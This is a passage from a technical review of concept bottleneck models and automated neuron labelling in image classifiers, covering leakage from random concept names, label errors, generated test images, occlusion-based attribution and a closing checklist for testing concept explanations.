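$$E(k)\le \lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 \quad (k<d), \qquad E(k)=0 \quad (k\ge d)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 64 random concepts lower the bound by only an eighth, 256 halve it, and 512 bring it to zero. LaBo's 10,000 phrases for CUB are far beyond this point for any CLIP model.

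Yan and colleagues had already observed this effect. They replaced GPT-3's bird attributes with random strings of one to five English words and used CLIP ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 numbers. With 512 random phrases, accuracy on CUB was as good as with 512 attributes. With 256 it was hardly worse, probably because real features vary mostly along a few directions, but with 64 it fell sharply. In another test, phrases about wings in different colours did worse than random words when the list was long but better when it was short. Meaning therefore began to matter once the list was too short to reproduce the probe.

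They attribute the result to random text vectors being nearly perpendicular. The argument requires only that the vectors be linearly independent, and near-perpendicularity is doubtful for raw CLIP vectors, since the concept vectors in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* had an average cosine of 0.69.

A sparsity penalty makes copying harder, but only if it is strong. An exact copy usually needs weights on nearly every concept, as the small example needed both "pizza" and "aqueduct". If each class may use only five concepts, random directions are unlikely to include five that separate it from the others. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend comparing CBMs at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. Accuracy reported without the NEC is hard to interpret.

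### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet100 with ResNet-50 features. Linear CBMs exceeded 85% accuracy both with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and with terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. The 2,500 random strings outnumbered the 2,048 features, which was enough for the algebra to apply, and the sparsity penalty in the training loss was evidently too weak to prevent it.

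They then placed a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, between two linear layers in the concept predictor. After this change, accuracy was about 25 points lower with irrelevant concepts than with relevant ones. Without extra help from a linear probe during training, the non-linear version reached only 82.3% with relevant concepts, compared with 88.0% for the linear version and 91.3% for the probe.

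With that help, the non-linear CBM reached about 85% accuracy with relevant concepts, so its accuracy with irrelevant ones was roughly 60%. Guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. Most of the accuracy therefore remains when the concept names mean nothing, probably because the score for a meaningless string still measures the image embedding, and 2,500 such measurements together contain a lot of information about the picture.

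The 85% accuracy alone isn't evidence for the names. The relevant concepts may still contribute more than 25 points, because a model may use good concepts on photographs that another model gets right by other means. The ReLU doesn't rule out the shortcut in principle either. Any number $a$ equals $\text{ReLU}(a)-\text{ReLU}(-a)$, so a wide enough network with ReLUs can still compute a purely linear map. Anyone who publishes a CBM should report its accuracy with both random and real names.

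Tapli and colleagues also want to detect a bad list of concepts before training. They use the entropy measure from the comparison of encoders, which is low when a few concepts dominate a picture's scores. If the top concept scores 6 and the next 99 each score 2, the top concept gets 36% of the total after a softmax, and the entropy is 3.61, compared with a maximum of 4.61. A second version first averages the scores over all pictures of a class, so that a concept counts only if it stands out for the class as a whole.

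As a test, they mixed CUB attributes with random words in a ratio of three to one and removed the entries whose removal lowered the entropy most. They report that 17.9% of the removed entries were random words, compared with 13.7% when they removed entries at random. Since a quarter of the list was random words, random removal should give about 25%, so the percentages may describe something else. The improvement is small in any case. The measure also can't detect leakage, where concept scores carry class information that the concepts' names don't account for, because it doesn't measure how the class layer will use the scores.

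### Concepts that stand in for a class

Sparsity fails as a safeguard if a single concept score already identifies the class. De Santis and colleagues found this problem in VLG-CBM. To save computing time, VLG-CBM runs its detector for a concept only on pictures of the classes for which the language model proposed that concept. Suppose "bird pizza" is on the list for the cardinal and the detector marks it as present in half of the cardinal photographs. Because the detector is never run for "bird pizza" on other species, every positive example is a cardinal, and a unit trained on these labels learns to detect cardinals.

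They replaced every concept for CUB with "bird" and a random word, such as "bird pizza", and kept the assignment of phrases to classes. They measured sparsity by the number of contributing concepts (NCC), the average number needed to account for 95% of the absolute contributions to a class's score. For the cardinal above, it would be four. With random phrases, VLG-CBM came close to the accuracy of the original classifier at an NCC of about 1.5, which means it needed only one or two meaningless concepts per prediction.

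When the detector checked every picture for every concept, accuracy fell with both real and random phrases, and the real ones did slightly better at high sparsity. Srivastava and colleagues had reported that VLG-CBM beat earlier methods by 4 to 51 percentage points at five effective concepts. Some of that lead probably came from how it assigned labels.

Leakage also affects M-CBM. Its real concepts did better than random phrases when three to five concepts accounted for a decision, but the two performed similarly with about ten or more. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that CBMs with random words still do much better than chance, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't remove it.

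### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) asked how accurate a concept bottleneck model (CBM) could be if its concept scores contained only the information described by the concept names. They trained classifiers on the labels that annotators had given each photograph for 112 concepts. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with 72.6% for the hand-labelled CBM they audited.

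The usual training labels explain part of the difference. Researchers normally take a majority vote for each species and give all its pictures the same labels. These species labels agree with the labels for the individual photographs only about 82% of the time, but the CBM agreed with them about 95% of the time. Since many of the concepts aren't visible in the picture, the CBM must have partly recognised the species and inferred what such birds usually look like.

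To trace the information, Saralajew and colleagues trained concept predictors that computed each score from only a small patch of the image. They then fitted a linear classifier to the concept scores.

| Largest area used for a score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
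| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the fall in species accuracy happens at the first step, where concept accuracy drops by only five points, so the concept scores evidently contained much information from elsewhere in the picture. Training the 33-pixel version on concepts and species together raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 71%, because the species loss made the scores match their named concepts less closely.

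Using small patches was not enough to make the scores respond to the right part. With species labels, the strongest patch was near the named part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model often used the head as evidence for the body, wings and tail. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

The 37.5% is a reference point rather than an upper limit, since only one person labelled each photograph and a yes-or-no label can't record how red a wing is. The networks in the table may also differ in more than patch size. The audited models learned from hand-made labels, so the numbers don't transfer directly to CBMs built on CLIP.

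CLIP shows signs of the same problem, though. Yan and colleagues predicted CUB species from the 312 attributes with 47.4% accuracy using the annotators' labels and 52.6% using CLIP's matching scores. Noise in the labels could explain the gap, but the scores may also contain information about the species that the attributes don't. As the tests of tails showed, CLIP's score for a part can depend more on the kind of animal than on whether the part is visible.

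*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared CBMs that use CLIP or a detector, with GPT-4o judging whether the concepts that contributed most to each prediction were present in the photograph. On CUB, the label-free model and LaBo had almost the same species accuracy (73.2% and 73.1%), but GPT-4o judged 44.7% of the label-free model's top concepts to be present, compared with 72.8% of LaBo's.

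They also blacked out the region that showed a concept and measured the concept's score again. On average, the scores were still 87% of their original value for the label-free model and 90% for VLG-CBM.

### Short explanations and correction by hand

Not all leakage is harmful. Saralajew and colleagues cite Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that a model with an incomplete concept list may need some extra information to be accurate and still respond properly to corrections. No list of 112 attributes, for example, covers everything that separates 200 species. Saralajew and colleagues themselves say researchers should find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

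LaBo beat a linear probe when both had few training pictures, which also counts in favour of CBMs. A model that only copied the probe would not be expected to beat it. LaBo's phrases may have supplied information about the classes that a handful of photographs could not. Confirming this would require repeating the comparison with random phrases and equally few pictures.

CBMs can also give short explanations at a moderate cost in accuracy. De Santis and colleagues compared several at an NCC of 5:

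| Model | Where the concepts come from | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | no concepts | 76.7% | 76.2% |
| Label-free CBM | language model | 58.1% | 62.2% |
| CBM on CLIP ViT-B/16 | SAE on CLIP | 48.1% | 60.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept checked in every picture | language model | 69.1% | too costly |
| M-CBM | SAE on the original classifier | 73.7% | 72.2% |

M-CBM loses three to four points. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, the concepts that contributed most to its decision were "black mask across eyes" (+4.64), "gray body with white underparts" (+1.75) and "white wingbars on gray wings" (+1.6). Two smaller contributions brought the total to 8.5, and the other 273 concepts together added nothing at the precision shown. A birdwatcher can check such a list in seconds. The CBM on CLIP's SAE directions chose the wrong species for the same photograph, and its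 main concepts included "colors", "kramer" and "field".

The strongest practical argument for a CBM is that people can correct it. If the bird in the invented example is really a scarlet tanager whose black wings are in bright reflected light, a user who notices this can raise the score for "black wings" from −1 to 2. The totals become 3.5 for the cardinal and 4.5 for the tanager, which corrects the label. De Santis and colleagues show a real case where their model mistook a skin lesion for a basal cell carcinoma because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" that weren't there. Setting that concept's score to zero gave the correct diagnosis.

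Yamaguchi and colleagues tested corrections on a larger scale by adding true attributes from the CUB labels to the concepts their method had chosen for each bird. Accuracy rose as they added more attributes. It fell fastest when they deleted the concepts with the largest weights first, but that is weaker evidence, as it was in EZPC's removal test.

Corrections are reliable only if the class layer learned to use each score as evidence for the concept it names. If the score for "black wings" mostly followed the shape of the head during training, the class layer learned to use it as evidence about the head. A user who looks at the wings and changes the score then gives the model false information about the head, and the new label may be right only by luck. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections. A direct test would correct one concept at a time on individually labeled photographs and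 compare the gain in accuracy with the gain from changing randomly chosen scores by the same amount.

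## Checking that a name is true of the image and of the model

Anyone who corrects a concept score or acts on an explanation assumes that the concept's name is right. The sentence "the classifier chose 'kit fox' because of the large ears" contains three claims, and each needs its own test. The claim about presence is that the photograph shows large ears. The claim about representation is that a neuron or some other part of the classifier responds to large ears. The claim about dependence is that the score for "kit fox" would change if the ears were not there.

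Tokas and colleagues give a case in which a concept is present but the output doesn't depend on it. They studied PRUE, a model that marks crop fields in satellite images, by hiding one kind of land cover at a time. Hiding farmland lowered the model's score for "field", while hiding marine waters left it almost unchanged. If the images did show the sea, as SigLIP's scores indicated, "marine waters" described them correctly but wasn't a reason for the output. This test doesn't show whether PRUE detects the sea and ignores it or doesn't detect it at all.

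### Labelled images and wrong labels

A direct way to test whether a named concept is present in an image is to compare matching scores with human labels. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that CLIP barely separates pictures with a part from pictures of the same class without it, so a high score alone does not show that the part is present. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a study of what regions of the human brain respond to, reports a similar problem with everyday scenes. It used CLIP to retrieve pictures of each concept from a pool of 120,000, but many did not clearly show the concept. The researchers had a second vision-language model, Qwen, check every picture. This is much faster than human labelling, but someone still needs to check a sample of Qwen's answers.

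Existing labels can also be wrong. Tokas and colleagues used a version of Broden that supplies cropped pictures with and without each concept. To find concepts that SigLIP could not express, they measured how well each concept vector separated the two sets. When they looked at the pictures for the worst concepts, they found that wrong labels had caused the poor separation. They dropped 27 of the 170 concepts, including "beak", "clock", "mouth" and "street".

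Removing bad labels makes sense, but this way of finding them favours SigLIP. A concept with equally bad labels stays on the list if SigLIP's output matches them. Nine of the 27 dropped concepts are parts, such as "eyebrow" and "handle", which CLIP-style models match badly even when the labels are right. The remaining 143 concepts are therefore probably easier for SigLIP than the full list. It would be fairer to check a random sample of pictures for every concept before computing any scores.

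New labels from people also contain errors. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that paid online raters were wrong about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 pictures. A rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of the 10 and wrongly mark about 129 of the others. If two such raters both mark a picture and their errors are independent, the chance that it shows the concept is still only 31%. If three raters all mark it, the chance is 75%. Rare concepts therefore need several raters per picture.

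### Generating pictures of a label

To test whether a neuron represents a concept, a user needs pictures of the concept, and no labelled collection covers every phrase that a labelling method might return. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, generate the pictures instead:

1. They give the neuron's label to an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, and produce a set of pictures.
2. They run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the target model and record the neuron's activation on each.
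3. They compare the two sets of activations.

One of their two measures is the AUC, here the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control photograph does. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

$$\text{MAD}=\frac{\bar a_{\text{generated}}-\bar a_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the neuron's average activation on a set and $s_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation of its activations on the control photographs.

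Kopf and colleagues first tried the method on output neurons, whose correct label is the class name. Across four classifiers, the correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen class names. The test can therefore reject a wrong name, though random class names are easy to reject.

They then compared three labelling methods on neurons near the end of six models. CLIP-Dissect chose labels from its usual 20,000 English words plus the dataset's class names. INVERT, which doesn't use CLIP, picks the dataset label whose images the neuron best separates from all others. MILAN is a network trained to describe the images that most activate a neuron. The table gives the average AUC over 50 neurons.

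| Target model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT leads or ties on AUC for five of the six models, but it also chooses its labels by AUC, which gives it an advantage. By MAD, CLIP-Dissect leads for five of the six. MILAN is close to chance, partly because it produces labels such as "white areas" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. Another method, FALCON, was also near chance in a separate test on ResNet-18. In that test, scores were generally lower for neurons in earlier layers, which tend to respond to simpler patterns.

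### Labels that are too narrow

A label can pass this test and still describe only part of what a neuron responds to. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds only to pets.

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap of the two groups |
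|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether the label fits measures only the first column, where "animal" does as well as "pet". Generating pictures from the label measures only the second column. "Dog" looks perfect on this test because every generated dog activates the neuron, but the test doesn't show that cats activate it too. The overlap, which is the number of pictures in both groups divided by the number in either, is highest for "pet".

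The measures themselves were tested on neurons with known labels by randomly removing half of the pictures from the set marked as showing the concept. A sound measure should then give a lower score. CoSy's version of the AUC fell for only 53% of neurons and the MAD for 60%, while the Pearson correlation between activation and concept fell for 99%. Correlation, overlap, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve all passed both this test and the reverse one, in which extra pictures were marked at random.

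Computing a correlation requires labelling every photograph in a collection, or in a well-chosen sample, by whether it shows the concept. This is much more work than generating a few dozen pictures. CoSy is therefore a good way to reject labels whose generated pictures don't activate a neuron at all, but a user who wants to know whether "dog" should be "pet" needs ordinary photographs of both dogs and other pets.

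### A label search that uses the same pictures

Generated pictures can also guide the search for a label. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that suit the neuron and five random ones. Given their scores, a language model proposes a new phrase. Stable Diffusion XL draws five pictures of it, and the phrase's score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one summary phrase, and the highest-scoring phrase overall becomes the label. For one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the best starting phrase was "pool table", which scored 0.88. In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and remained the best.

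LINE reached an average AUC of 0.95 in the CoSy test, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. The scores for CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are lower than in the original study, partly because the researchers removed the dataset class names that Kopf and colleagues had added to CLIP-Dissect's word list. LINE still started from ImageNet's class names. Just choosing the starting name that scored best on generated pictures gave 0.90, so the rounds with the language model account for less than half of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect.

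LINE and the test also used the same image generator. When LINE searched with a different one, FLUX.1, its AUC fell to 0.93, so the shared generator explains only a little of its lead. On real photographs, the researchers correlated each neuron's activations with SigLIP's scores for that neuron's label. LINE still had the highest average correlation, but only narrowly, at 0.047 against 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect, which has a language model summarise captions of the neuron's top images. Describe-and-Dissect had come last by AUC. Correlations this low mean that even the best labels accounted for very little of the neurons' behaviour, at least as SigLIP measures it.

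### Hiding a concept and measuring the output

A neuron can respond to large ears without affecting the label "kit fox". The direct way to test whether the label depends on the ears is to remove them and run the classifier again. Hide and Seek, which Tokas and colleagues published in October 2026, automates this test. It uses SigLIP to find the 50 pictures in a collection that best match the concept vector, then hides the patches in each picture that match the concept unusually well.

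There are seven ways to hide a patch, including blurring it, painting it black and changing only its hue. If $\tilde{x}_f$ is picture $x$ with filling $f$ and $\phi$ is SigLIP's image encoder, the method uses the filling that maximises

$$\cos\big(\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde{x}_f),\ \mathbf{v}_c\big)$$

so that what disappears from the embedding resembles the concept as closely as possible. The target model $M$ then gives the probability of the class for both versions. The difference is the concept's attribution for that picture, and the score for the whole set divides the average difference by the standard deviation $s_c$:

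$$a_i=M(x_i)-M(\tilde{x}_i),\qquad A_c=\frac{\bar a}{s_c}$$

The division lowers the score of concepts with erratic effects, but it also hides how large the effects are. In this invented example, each concept has three pictures:

| Hidden concept | Drops in the probability of "kit fox" | Average drop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| large ears | 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| sand | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
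| grass | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.02 | 4.0 |

Grass ties with large ears because its tiny effect is so consistent. A user should therefore report the average drop alongside the score.

Hide and Seek needs only the target model's outputs, so it also works on models that are not classifiers. Tokas and colleagues applied it to ten captioning models and measured how much hiding an object changed the balance of male and female words in the captions. In nine of the models, a visible tie shifted the captions towards male words.

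To check the method on classifiers, they compared its ranking of concepts with reference attributions. They produced these attributions by painting the concept black in 100 pictures, using outlines drawn for a face dataset (CelebA) and regions found by an object detector for everyday scenes (COCO-Stuff). The table gives the rank correlations. TCAV is Kim and colleagues' method based on concept activation vectors. The surrogate is a concept bottleneck model that uses SigLIP and learns to imitate the classifier.

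| Method | Faces, ResNet-18 | Faces, ViT | Faces, ConvNeXt | Scenes, ResNet-18 | Scenes, ViT | Scenes, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.615 | 0.507 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.257 |
| TCAV | 0.319 | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Surrogate | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.291 | 0.163 | 0.211 | 0.214 |

Hide and Seek has the highest correlation in every column, but on everyday scenes its ranking agrees only loosely with the reference.

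### A reference that also hides things

The reference and Hide and Seek both cover part of the picture. A large dark patch may disturb a classifier whatever it covers, which would raise the agreement between the two without showing that either is right about the concept.

Tokas and colleagues reply with a second experiment. They added a block, coloured by class, to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures and trained a classifier at each of 11 levels. The more often the block appears, the more a classifier can rely on it instead of on real concepts, so attributions to real concepts should shrink. Hide and Seek's attributions did shrink, and their average size correlated with a measure of how little the classifier relied on the block, at 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on scenes. The correlations for TCAV were 0.27 and −0.42.

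This is good evidence that the attributions respond to what the classifier has learned, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Once a classifier relies on the block, hiding almost anything else should matter less, so a method that covered random patches might pass too. The experiment also tests the average size of the attributions, while the objection is about their ranking. A stronger test would be to train classifiers to rely on real concepts to known degrees and check whether the method ranks those concepts correctly.

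SigLIP's mistakes can also affect the result, because SigLIP selects the pictures, the patches and the filling. If its vector for "tail" responds to the whole cat, the method may cover the cat's face and attribute the effect to the tail. The method also finds 50 pictures for every phrase, even if none shows the concept. When Tokas and colleagues took their pictures from UTKFace, whose tight crops often leave out hair and necklaces, the correlation on faces fell from 0.615 to 0.463. Looking at the masked pictures should catch many of these errors. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in each picture would show how much of the drop comes from the patch itself.

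A result near zero can also mislead, because the model may have other evidence for the same answer. PRUE takes two images of the same land, one from planting season and one from harvest. Hiding complex cultivation patterns in only one image had almost no effect, but hiding them in both had a large effect. The simplest explanation is that either image is enough for the model. Similarly, a classifier that can recognise a kit fox by its ears or its tail may keep its answer when only one is hidden. Users should therefore also hide likely concepts in pairs.

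Some concepts have no region to hide. Lighting affects the whole picture, so this method can't measure how much a model depends on it.

### Removing an object with an image editor

Covering an object with a black patch produces an image unlike most training photographs. An image-editing model can remove the object more naturally. LINE took photographs that strongly activated a neuron and used such a model to remove whatever the neuron's label named. After the model removed a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another, the corresponding neurons' activations fell almost to zero.

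In other cases the editor left part of the object in place or changed something unrelated. Some edited pictures also had a different resolution from the original, which may have lowered the activation by itself. A useful control is to remove an unrelated object of similar size and save both versions at the same resolution.

This experiment measured the neuron's activation, so it is evidence about representation. The same edited pictures could also test dependence if the user recorded the classifier's score for the class before and after the edit.

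### When one encoder proposes and grades a name

Suppose CLIP's score for "tail" mostly responds to cats. CLIP-Dissect might then label a cat neuron "tail". If the user checks the label by correlating the neuron's activations with CLIP's scores for "tail", the correlation will be high, because CLIP-Dissect chose the label using nearly the same comparison. The check is circular because any error in CLIP's scores affects both the choice of label and the check.

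Automatic grading with CLIP is common because it is cheaper than paying human raters. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), for example, used no human raters and relied partly on CLIP as a "human proxy" to judge whether the pictures for a concept belong together. It also compared its concept detectors with human annotations, a more independent check.

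A second encoder can catch mistakes peculiar to the first, such as one badly placed text vector. Bouanani and colleagues assigned labels with CLIP and graded them with SigLIP. But SigLIP was also trained on web captions, so it may share CLIP's tendency to score a part by the kind of animal. The way labels are graded also affects which method does best. In their tests, Linear Explanations, a method that fits concept scores to a neuron's whole range of activations, did best when SigLIP graded the labels, while their own method did best when they measured the neuron's response to generated pictures.

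Human raters can recognise a missing tail even if both encoders miss it. Their main drawback is the time and money they require. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants needed 25 minutes on average to judge two neurons. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues cut the estimated cost of rating 1,000 labels from $108,000 to $720. They showed raters mainly the pictures that matter most to the correlation, corrected for that choice, and combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. The table compares their grades for a ResNet-50 with grades from SigLIP alone. It includes MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments on a neuron, and a version of Linear Explanations that used SigLIP to find its labels.

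| Labelling method | SigLIP alone | Raters and SigLIP | Raters alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.211 | 0.178 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.182 | 0.150 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.158 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.122 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column, so its success isn't only a result of using SigLIP twice. But its lead over the next-best method shrinks from 0.051 with SigLIP alone to 0.021 with raters alone, and each of the raters' averages has a standard error of about 0.01. Describe-and-Dissect rises from fourth place to second.

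The middle column is partly dependent on SigLIP, because it uses SigLIP's score, limited to between 0.001 and 0.999, as the starting probability that a picture shows the concept. If two raters mark a picture, the final probability is 0.98 when the starting probability is 0.5, but 0.04 when it is 0.001. The ratings alone are therefore a better check on SigLIP.

A name can be checked without the encoder's scores by generating pictures of the label and measuring the neuron's response to them. This doesn't help if the generator makes the same association as the encoder. A request for "a tail" will probably produce a whole animal, so a cat neuron could still pass as a tail neuron. Some fields also lack a suitable generator. Bouanani and colleagues had none for skin lesions, so they relied on a second encoder specialised in dermatology.

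### Checklist

1. Write down whether the explanation claims presence, representation, dependence or some combination.
2. For presence, test the phrase on labelled pictures of the same class with and without the concept, after checking a random sample of the labels.
3. For representation, generate pictures of the label and record the neuron's response. Then use ordinary photographs to check whether a broader or narrower label fits better.
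4. For dependence, hide or remove the concept and record the change in the model's output. Look at the altered pictures, and compare the change with that from altering an equally large area elsewhere.
5. If hiding one concept has no effect, hide it together with others that could take its place.
6. Grade the name with something that did not help to choose it, and have people judge at least a sample.
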